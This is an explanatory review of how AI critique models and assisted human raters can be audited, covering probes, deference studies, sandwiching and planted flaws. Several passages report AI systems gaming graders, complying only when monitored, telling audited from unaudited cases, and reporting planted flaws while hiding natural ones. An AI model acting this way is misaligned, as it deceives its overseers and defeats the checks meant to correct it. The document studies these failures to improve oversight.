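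Easy-to-hard training did better at detecting malicious computer commands when the available examples were almost all safe. The researchers scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe trained on number sizes reached 0.87 with the larger model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model, the same probe reached only 0.67.

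These experiments are a harsh test in some ways. Comparing two numbers is very different from checking a written solution, and a varied set of easy examples that included misleading opinions might have produced a better probe. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more datasets of simple statements, but early results were similar. They didn't test fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with political claims is unrealistic. Llama 3.1 is also two years old. The results therefore don't show that current critique models would make the same mistakes.

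They do show that a method can work well on standard tests and then follow the wrong feature when that feature is more noticeable than the right one. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures because they had the right answers. They warn that on hard cases, where nobody has the right answers, a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

### Models that respond to oversight

An imitator fails on hard cases because it has learned the wrong task. A more capable model might instead give good answers only where people can check them. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), Leike warns that superhuman models would probably understand when people were taking a leap of faith and trusting answers they couldn't check. He calls this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He doesn't favour taking the leap, and would prefer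 to use generalization alongside other checks.

A spot-check on easy cases makes this sort of behaviour simple. If the auditor only checks changes that have fewer than twenty lines, touch one file and use no outside libraries, the critique model can tell whether a change is eligible for an audit without any information about when audits take place. The auditor picks at random, but only from eligible changes, so a two-thousand-line change has no chance of being picked.

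Two studies from 2026 provide evidence that models can behave in related ways. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that aim at a grader's approval instead of what their developers want. Such a model behaves the same way as one that aims at what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that as a test.

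They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on some other tasks. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

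In AI-assisted evaluation, the human raters may also grade the AI's critiques. A critique model optimized for their approval would report bugs they are likely to confirm, and would gain no approval by mentioning a flaw they couldn't recognize. On easy cases, the critiques that raters approve of are mostly the accurate ones.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied models that comply with a rule only when someone is monitoring them. They built a model with a strong goal of helping users and knowledge of how oversight works, then trained it in simulated workplaces where company rules limited how helpful it could be. Every training episode was monitored, so always complying and complying only under monitoring earned the same reward. The gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance widened during training. It mostly didn't widen in a comparison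 model without the added traits, and it widened in only some of the other models they tried. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't create the behaviour, but the reward couldn't remove it either.

Neither study involved critique models or human raters. A hard case also differs from an unmonitored one, since someone still reads the critique and may investigate further. The studies support the argument from the two reporters by providing evidence that training can strengthen a difference that doesn't show up in the behaviour the developers reward.

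### Whether training favours the truthful evaluator

If two evaluators match the labels equally well, something other than the labels determines which one training produces. Supporters of the hopeful view expect training to produce the truthful one, because a capable model has already worked out whether the code is correct and only has to report it, while an imitator also needs a model of how people reason.

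Christiano and colleagues consider in detail whether penalizing complexity during training would produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator. It might, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size, while the translation can grow until simulating a person is simpler. For example, if a predictor described the world in terms of atoms, it would take a complicated rule to work out how many people are in a room.

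Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing slow answers somewhat better, because the human simulator must work out a person's conclusions from scratch, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated. This advantage disappears if people's reasoning about the training cases is easy to simulate. They could not rule out that some set of training cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

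The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn this reward without becoming more truthful. It could use the predictor's internal state like a random number to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would vary a great deal but still reflect only what a person could see.

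These arguments are about what could happen, but supporters of the hopeful view can point to experimental evidence. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their program searched for a set of labels that the model could predict from one another and that contained no contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct. On arithmetic solutions and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones.

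One of their tasks was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. They chose it because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on test examples, while the model trained on its own labels reached 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. Showing the model people's labels worked less well. This fits the idea that a model can already have a concept and apply it where people fail. It is also a reason to worry about learning from human verdicts, which can pull a model toward human mistakes.

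The method depends on the concept being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, and it did no better than guessing. Truth is presumably a more prominent concept than a preference for poems that mention the sun, but Canavan and colleagues found features that were more prominent than truth. Their prompting method, which is related to the one in Wen's study but takes less compute, didn't reliably overcome the problem.

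Training may therefore favour the truthful evaluator in many ordinary cases, and the successes of easy-to-hard training described earlier are some evidence that it does. But this, like the training studies, only makes a truthful evaluator more likely before the audit begins.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

If an evaluator might give an untruthful verdict, a developer could try to get the right answer from its activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this with 96 models that they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model learned to label a sum true for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

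The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice. On these prompts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either one, the same ambiguity as with the two reporters. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, using prompts with Bob, where the model's output was often wrong.

The probes' outputs mostly matched the truth. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to match Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 on them, and one trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. This is direct evidence that easy examples can lead to a truthful reading on hard cases even when the model's own answer is false.

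The result varied a lot by task. With the best type of probe, recovery was 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 40% on science questions. The result also depended on the probe's layer in the network. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The two unsupervised methods each recovered 54% of the gap using only easy examples, but 15% and 36% using all the examples.

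Mallen and colleagues also tested something close to the auditing question: whether, across layers and models, a probe's score on Alice's easy questions predicted its score on Bob's questions. It did so well for the unsupervised probes but much less reliably for the probes trained on labels, some of which did well on Alice's easy questions and badly on Bob's. The study had no human raters, but it is a rare case in which researchers scored many evaluators on both easy cases and cases where the model's output was untrustworthy.

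Another reason for caution is that the researchers deliberately created models with simple errors and a name that switched them on. A real critique model might not keep the right answer in such a readable form. Most of Bob's errors are also unlike the conclusions a human reviewer would reach. The most humanlike one may be the belief that the largest city in a region is its capital, but the models barely learned that error, so the figures for that task are too noisy to use. The experiment mainly shows that probes can separate the truth from a model's output, not that they can separate it from what a person would believe.

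*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It found that truth probes worked well on new datasets, but notes that they may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. The study also used false claims that people in a particular era had believed. A probe for whether the era had believed a claim had a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. If models represent what people believe separately from what is true, a developer may be able to tell the two apart. But an imitator could then also use the representation of what people believe.

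A developer can also look for signs that the model is working in an unusual way, rather than use a probe to find the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the model's typical activity on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each hard question departed from it. Their best detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. To use such a detector, a developer would have to choose how unusual a case must be to be flagged. Because the reference cases are all easy, honest answers to hard questions may also look unusual, which could cause many false alarms.

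These probes and detectors require access to the critique model's activations, so an auditor who sees only the critiques and verdicts can't use them. Even with access, an auditor still needs some reason to trust them on hard cases.

### What easy cases can still rule out

An audit can be useful without proving that an evaluator is truthful. Many bad evaluators are simply careless, and people can see their mistakes in a ten-line code change. If a critique tool fails on a change that short, we can conclude without a theory of generalization that it isn't ready for longer code.

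Suppose an auditor starts an audit thinking that a tool has a 60% chance of being truthful, a 20% chance of being an imitator and a 20% chance of being careless. Truthful tools and imitators always pass, and careless tools pass 5% of the time. If the tool passes, the chance that it is careless falls from 20% to about 1%. The chance that it is truthful rises to 74%, and that it is an imitator to 25%.

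The audit raised the probability that the tool is truthful, which is a real gain for little effort. It also raised the probability that the tool is an imitator, because it ruled out most of the other explanations for bad verdicts on hard cases. The tool is still three times as likely to be truthful as to be an imitator, the same ratio as before the audit. To change that ratio, the auditor would need harder cases, where people's usual verdict is wrong but somebody knows the right one.

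## Whether people use AI help the same way on easy and hard cases

The three views are mostly about the assistant, but raters can overrule a bad critique of a ten-line change. With a two-thousand-line change, they may have little choice but to accept a bad critique. A spot-check on short changes would then mainly test the raters, even though the verdicts on long changes would depend mainly on the assistant.

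### A simple model of reliance

Suppose a rater relies on her own check in a share *s* of cases and follows the assistant in the rest. Let *q* be the accuracy of her own checks and *r* the accuracy of the assistant. Then:

accuracy of assisted verdicts = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

In this invented example, the assistant gets worse by the same amount on both kinds of case:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
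|---|---|---|
| How often the rater relies on her own check (*s*) | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy of her own checks (*q*) | 98% | 60% |
| Assisted accuracy if the assistant is right 70% of the time | 95.2% | 68% |
| Assisted accuracy if the assistant is right 50% of the time | 93.2% | 52% |
| Loss | 2 points | 16 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point loss at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 2,100 easy cases for each version of the assistant. With 300 cases for each, her chance would be less than 20%. About 140 hard cases for each version would be enough to detect the 16-point loss, but somebody would have to know the right answers to those cases.

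In the extreme case, the rater always relies on her own check when a case is easy. Her verdicts are then the same whether the assistant is excellent or chooses at random, so the agreement rate contains no information about the assistant.

Following the assistant on hard cases can improve a rater's accuracy. In the example, the rater's own checks on hard cases are right only 60% of the time, so she does better by following an assistant that is right 70% of the time. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, her accuracy on hard cases would be 88%. Someone who takes the hopeful view can therefore accept that raters defer on hard cases and still expect good verdicts. But whether the verdicts are good depends on the assistant's accuracy, which the agreement rate on easy cases barely measures.

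### Help on a task people could already judge

In one of the first large experiments with AI critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to look for flaws in short summaries, a task where raters could check the help. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters with help saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. People reported about 50% more flaws with help.

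Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. To check whether the extra flaws that raters reported with help were real, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers to judge every reported flaw. The writers accepted 71% of those reported with help and 73% of those reported without it.

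Raters relied heavily on the model. Most of the flaws they reported with its help came from its critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. But they probably also rejected many bad ones, because the share of valid reports hardly fell when they had the model's help, even though people in a separate test found its critiques substantially less helpful than human critiques.

Raters could do this because they had the passage in front of them. If a critique claimed that a summary left out an important event, they could look for the event. The experiment shows that people can benefit from imperfect help when they can check it, as they can in a spot-check on easy cases. The experiment didn't test summaries that people couldn't judge, such as those of technical papers in an unfamiliar field.

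### Deference on questions people cannot judge

People can also get good results with AI help by following a rule that involves no checking. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* re-examines their data. On factual questions from MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all.

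The researchers suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This rule can do better than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody ever notices a model error. It is the extreme case of the reliance model, in which *s* is 100% on easy cases and 0% on hard ones. A rater who followed this rule would pass a spot-check on easy cases no matter which assistant they used.

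The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. The rule wouldn't have worked there, since nobody had time to read the whole story.

The researchers then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers. In the first experiment, described in the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people chose between two answers before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The AI's answers, collected beforehand, were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them all.

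On average, participants moved less toward the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Each participant had one question that the AI had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 40 of these conversations, people got the AI to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. People who first read AI-written arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

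People had much more time in the second experiment. 
In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about twenty minutes researching each one online, without other AI tools. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, about the same as GPT-4's 75%.

Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Some said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know where to look. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions the AI got wrong and judged that only 39% of those suggestions would have led a non-expert toward the right answer.

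Similarly, in code review, a rater who spends an hour on a long change and finds no sign of a missing permission check may become more confident in a critique that lists no problems. That inference is sound for a ten-line change, because she can read all of it.

None of these questions was easy for the participants, so the experiments can't show how deference changes with difficulty. The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old. The contrast with the summaries fits the idea that people defer to help only when they can't check it, but the tasks, raters and form of help also differed.

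The other evidence is indirect. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports computer simulations in which a measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones. With a more accurate AI, it reached only 0.16 on hard tasks. These results come from the researchers' assumptions about how people behave rather than from observing people.

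People may also follow bad advice when they don't need help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants questions that an AI usually got wrong and let them decline to answer. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some people with access must have abandoned correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

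A spot-check can expose careless raters as well as faulty tools, since raters who follow bad critiques of ten-line changes will probably follow bad critiques of long ones too. But raters who overrule bad critiques of short changes may do so only because the changes are short, so they might still follow bad critiques of long ones.

### What happens when raters see evidence without a verdict

How much people defer also depends on what the assistant shows them. Jain and colleagues tested this by varying the help while keeping the cases the same. Their AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual people correctly judged 75.1%. When the researchers used a majority vote of people for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict for the rest, 89.3% of the judgments were correct.

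They next looked for help that would make people more accurate on those 280 sentences. One group of raters worked without help. Nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output, which consisted of search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. One of the nine saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table compares three of the ten groups:

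| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI material | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Showing raters search results with quotations was the only form of help that significantly improved their overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the over-reliance didn't show in overall accuracy. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score.

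Showing raters search results alone or opposing arguments made little difference, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. The opposing arguments were also twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

These results don't quite fit the simple model, which assumes that people follow the assistant equally often whether it is right or wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would have had to follow it about half the time to reach 86% when it was right, but only about a quarter of the time to end up at 45% when it was wrong. They therefore recognized some of the bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.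 Raters can probably do this best on easy cases, because they know enough to recognize a mistake.

The split between right and wrong verdicts is also rough. An AI can find useful quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, which may be why the quotations did no harm. A rater who sees only the quotations has to draw her own conclusion. In code review, the equivalent might be a tool that highlights the lines where a program handles permissions without judging whether they are correct. Such a tool could still mislead a reviewer by leaving out the lines that contain the flaw.

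Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were correct 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, even with the bonus. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by contrast, people who were rewarded for accuracy consulted the AI less and answered more questions correctly. One difference is that these people could choose whether to ask for advice, while Jain and colleagues' assisted raters had it on the screen.

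*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Help that the paper calls Top-2 raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Even so, people who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

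Both studies selected cases by the AI's confidence, not by how hard they were for people. The 280 sentences were difficult for the AI, and people without help did better on them than it did. A rater should usually trust her own judgment there, but on a long code change the assistant may well be more accurate than she is. The sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people without help, so the studies can't show how the same raters would behave on cases chosen to be easy or hard for people.

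The results show that the best form of help can depend on the cases. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some other forms of help worked better than search results with quotations. An auditor who compared critique tools only on cases that were easy for the AI could choose one that shows its verdict, and then find that raters rely on it too much when cases are too hard for the AI.

### Estimating how much raters defer

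Auditors sometimes ask raters how much they trust a tool, but this doesn't measure how much they rely on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that people may follow bad advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision, not only because they trust the system too much.

A better measure comes from what raters do. If the tool gives a verdict, an auditor can count how often assisted raters reach the same verdict and compare that with how often unassisted raters happen to reach it. In the simple model:

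*s* = (1 − assisted match rate) / (1 − unassisted match rate)

Suppose unassisted raters reach the tool's verdict on 60% of long code changes, and assisted raters on 92%. Then *s* is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%, so assisted raters follow the tool in 80% of cases. On short changes, the match rates might be 70% without help and 73% with it, which gives an *s* of 90%.

An auditor can use this calculation on hard cases because it doesn't require anyone to know the right verdicts. It measures how much the quality of the verdicts depends on the tool, but not whether the raters were right to follow it. Raters who spot good advice could have the same match rate as raters who accept everything. The estimate is also unreliable when unassisted raters nearly always reach the same verdict as the tool, as they would on easy cases if the tool is good.

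If *s* falls sharply as changes get longer, the auditor shouldn't expect the agreement rate on short changes to hold for long ones. If *s* stays high, raters are still using their own judgment, but that judgment may be poor on long changes.

### When the unassisted raters change

An audit uses unassisted verdicts as its standard of comparison, but the accuracy of those verdicts can change over time. When Jain and colleagues tested unassisted raters at several points, individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in the last, after the pool had gained experience. The AI they were compared with stayed at 87.7%.

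As a result, search results with quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the 280 sentences with low AI confidence. Showing raters the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, had looked harmless on average in the earlier wave, but on these sentences it lowered their accuracy to 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% of unassisted raters.

The apparent benefit of help also depended on when the ratings were collected. When the researchers used evidence-assisted ratings from an intermediate wave for the 280 sentences, people and AI combined reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unassisted ratings from the first wave. Some of the assisted raters had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the gain. In the last wave, where they collected both kinds of rating over the same period, the gain was only 0.2 percentage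 points, from 90.3% without help to 90.5% with it.

Practice may not be the only reason the unassisted raters improved. The last wave was open to the whole pool, including people who had worked with the AI's help in earlier experiments. Those people might have learned from the AI how to search for evidence, or which kinds of claim to doubt. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of practice.

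For *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues asked people with a relevant education to look for problems in AI answers to questions about climate change. In this work, done in 2023, raters with help saw critiques written by GPT-4, some of which quoted Wikipedia. On one set of answers, the researchers compared three groups: raters with help, raters who had never had it, and raters who had used it in earlier studies but didn't have it now.

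Raters who had previously used AI critiques reported more problems than raters who had never seen them, but fewer than raters who still had them. The previous users had seen no critiques of these particular answers, so the earlier critiques must have changed how they judged, unless the groups differed in some other way.

Bulian and colleagues interpret this as learning. They also wrote thirty answers with known problems, and a majority of three raters found the problem in 77% of them with help and 60% without. The difference is about five answers, but it suggests the critiques pointed to real problems. They acknowledge that the critiques may also have convinced raters of problems that weren't there. Someone who has read hundreds of critiques could learn both good and bad habits from them.

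Either kind of habit can distort a spot-check. In an invented example, a critique tool flags any code without comments, even when the code works. Raters who have never used the tool accept 90% of uncommented changes, raters who are using it accept 60%, and raters who used it last month accept 70%. An auditor who uses the third group as her unassisted baseline finds a 10-point difference, although the tool lowered acceptance by 30 points. The agreement rate is higher than it would be with the first group because the tool influenced both sets of verdicts.

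If the raters have instead learned to notice real bugs, their unassisted verdicts are a more accurate standard than before. An auditor can use them, along with expert review, to check whether a verdict is right. But they still don't show how people would judge if the tool had never existed, so an auditor who wants to know how the tool has changed people's judgments needs raters it hasn't influenced.

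In an online discussion of the fact-checking research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are by definition the authority on human values. A commenter objected that treating human answers as accurate by definition is convenient on easy problems but fails on hard ones. The researchers replied that people can still misjudge their own values, depending on time pressure, expertise and incentives. There is even less reason to treat unassisted judgments as correct by definition on factual questions, such as whether code works.

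### Who should give the unassisted verdicts

The unassisted verdicts should come from people who have never used the critique tool. Withholding the critique of a particular case isn't enough if they have read the tool's critiques of hundreds of others. For the same reason, turning off the help for regular raters one day a month would be easy but would give a poor standard for comparison.

If the unassisted raters are newcomers and the assisted ones have a year of experience, differences in skill will look like effects of the AI help. The simplest solution is to divide new raters at random into two panels when they start. Both panels get the same training and judge the same number of cases, but only one uses the AI tool. The auditor then collects both sets of verdicts over the same period and repeats the comparison as the raters gain experience.

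The unassisted panel also has to stay unassisted, and people who work from home can easily put a difficult case into a chatbot. In the second experiment of *Confirmation bias*, the researchers told participants not to use other AI systems and had them record their screens. An auditor could take the same precautions. But by 2026 it would be hard to find code reviewers who have never read AI feedback, so an auditor can realistically keep people away from one tool but not from every pattern that AI tools share.

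An organization that has already given the tool to all its raters can recruit a small outside group to judge some of the same easy cases as the regular raters, with neither group using the tool. An expert can then review the cases where the two groups disagree. If the regular raters mostly find real bugs that the outsiders miss, they have become better reviewers. If they mostly reject working code for reasons the tool often gives, their unassisted verdicts are no longer a fair test of the tool.

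## Checks that reach beyond easy cases

A spot-check contains no hard cases, even when its panel is perfectly unassisted, and a graded audit has to stop where people can no longer judge alone. To find out how well assisted raters judge a two-thousand-line code change, an auditor needs evidence about the right verdict that ordinary raters can't supply. It might come from an expert, from a flaw the auditor planted, from running the code, or from a second AI.

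### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests an oversight method by having non-experts use it on questions whose answers experts know. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts work with the model but without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. Like raters with a long code change, the non-experts have a capable but unreliable assistant and can't be sure when it is right.

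Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People could chat with a model while answering MMLU questions or timed questions about a long story. The researchers simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts. *Confirmation bias* later re-examined the data from this experiment.

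| Accuracy | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone but well below the experts. They also became much more confident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time, a gap that a spot-check on easy questions couldn't have revealed.

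The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group for doing far better alone than the others. The design requires this, but it removes people the model might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. Their accuracy barely improved as they went along, but the feedback let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked, and raters on real hard cases don't get that feedback.

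Later results have been mixed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected assisted and unassisted judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items with reference answers. One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers with reasons. The other split the task into subtasks and filled in those the model answered consistently. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks.

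These averages hide a large drop on items that the model got wrong when it answered alone. Committee accuracy on those items fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. In one dataset, raters judged whether an AI agent's plans were safe. Committees recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of help. People were fairly reliable on those plans, so a spot-check might have revealed that loss, but it wouldn't have measured the loss on items that people usually get wrong alone.

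The effect of help also depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested earlier versions of both methods, found that subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not raise it on three tests of detecting deception. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), legal reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than reviewers or the assistant alone. They followed some bad recommendations but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

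Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. On little-known scientific and technological topics, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Even after a debate, people's accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

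Researchers often save money by using weaker models in place of the non-experts. Leike became more optimistic about this in 2024, after a training method developed with small models also made solutions easier for people to check. But Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An auditor who tested only AI judges might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about people.

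Sandwiching stops working when nobody knows the answers. Some fields are getting close to that point. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this with *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the errors. The best model scored 0.94 out of 1 at telling correct medical solutions from flawed ones, while a single clinician scored 0.55. The answer key came from several clinicians, so a panel can still serve as the expert where one doctor can't. Results may also go out of date as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates all fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

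*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for questions too broad for any single expert, by asking each expert only to rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that is wrong on 30% of questions will have picked the excluded option on 10% of all questions, so the auditor can triple that 10% to estimate its error rate. This doesn't help with accept-or-reject verdicts, because anyone who can rule out one of two options already knows the answer.

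### Planted flaws

An auditor can also test raters on a code change that nobody fully understands. She takes a two-thousand-line change, removes one permission check and records what she did. Whatever else is wrong with the code, assisted raters should now reject it and mention the missing check. The share of these planted flaws that they find is a measurement on hard cases, which a spot-check can't provide.

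McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws to train and test CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as though they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help.

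Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs were also an unusual sample, since people had already caught all of them. CriticGPT had also adapted to its training, and before the researchers added a search step that produced longer critiques, it tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

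McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people judge code with natural errors. This appears to be the coding test that Leike found inconclusive. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the right one. The researchers call the results "broadly negative". People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and the critiques didn't help significantly. They suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, an early version that made only one attempt at each critique, while the solutions came from a great deal of sampling.

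A different mix of flaws can make a large difference to an audit. In this invented example, assisted raters find 90% of bugs that are confined to one line and 30% of bugs that involve several files:

| | One-line bugs | Bugs across files | Share that raters find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| Natural flaws | 30% | 70% | 48% |

People tend to plant flaws that are easy to create, and removing a line is easier than creating a faulty interaction between five files. The auditor can reduce this problem by reporting results for each type of flaw separately, but she can't plant a type of flaw that nobody has thought of.

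Planted flaws also don't show whether raters reject good code, since a rater who rejects everything will reject all the code with planted flaws. One remedy is to give the original code to other raters and compare the rejection rates. Leike notes that this works even when nobody knows how good the original is, because the altered version is most likely worse.

A capable critique model might detect that someone has tampered with the code. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered code and found that small models struggled but larger ones did better. The larger ones may have done better only because they were better at finding bugs. But if a model can recognize a planted flaw as a test, it could report that flaw and leave out natural ones.

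The auditor should also ask raters to name the flaw, because a rater can reject bad code for an invented reason. Recchia and colleagues scored models separately on detecting that a solution was flawed and on identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, several models were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse than the others at identifying the errors.

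In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human programmers identified it in 26%. The programmers often disagreed with one another, so some of the faults may have been ambiguous. Still, a correct verdict is weak evidence that a critique's reasoning was sound. If raters reject good and bad changes for the wrong reasons, their accuracy may not hold on different cases.

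Models made some of the errors in this collection naturally, while experts or models introduced others on purpose. Natural errors with expert annotations aren't artificial like planted ones, but they are expensive to collect, and an expert has to find them first. Recchia and colleagues warn that even the errors in their collection may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its judges.

### Outcomes and random expert review

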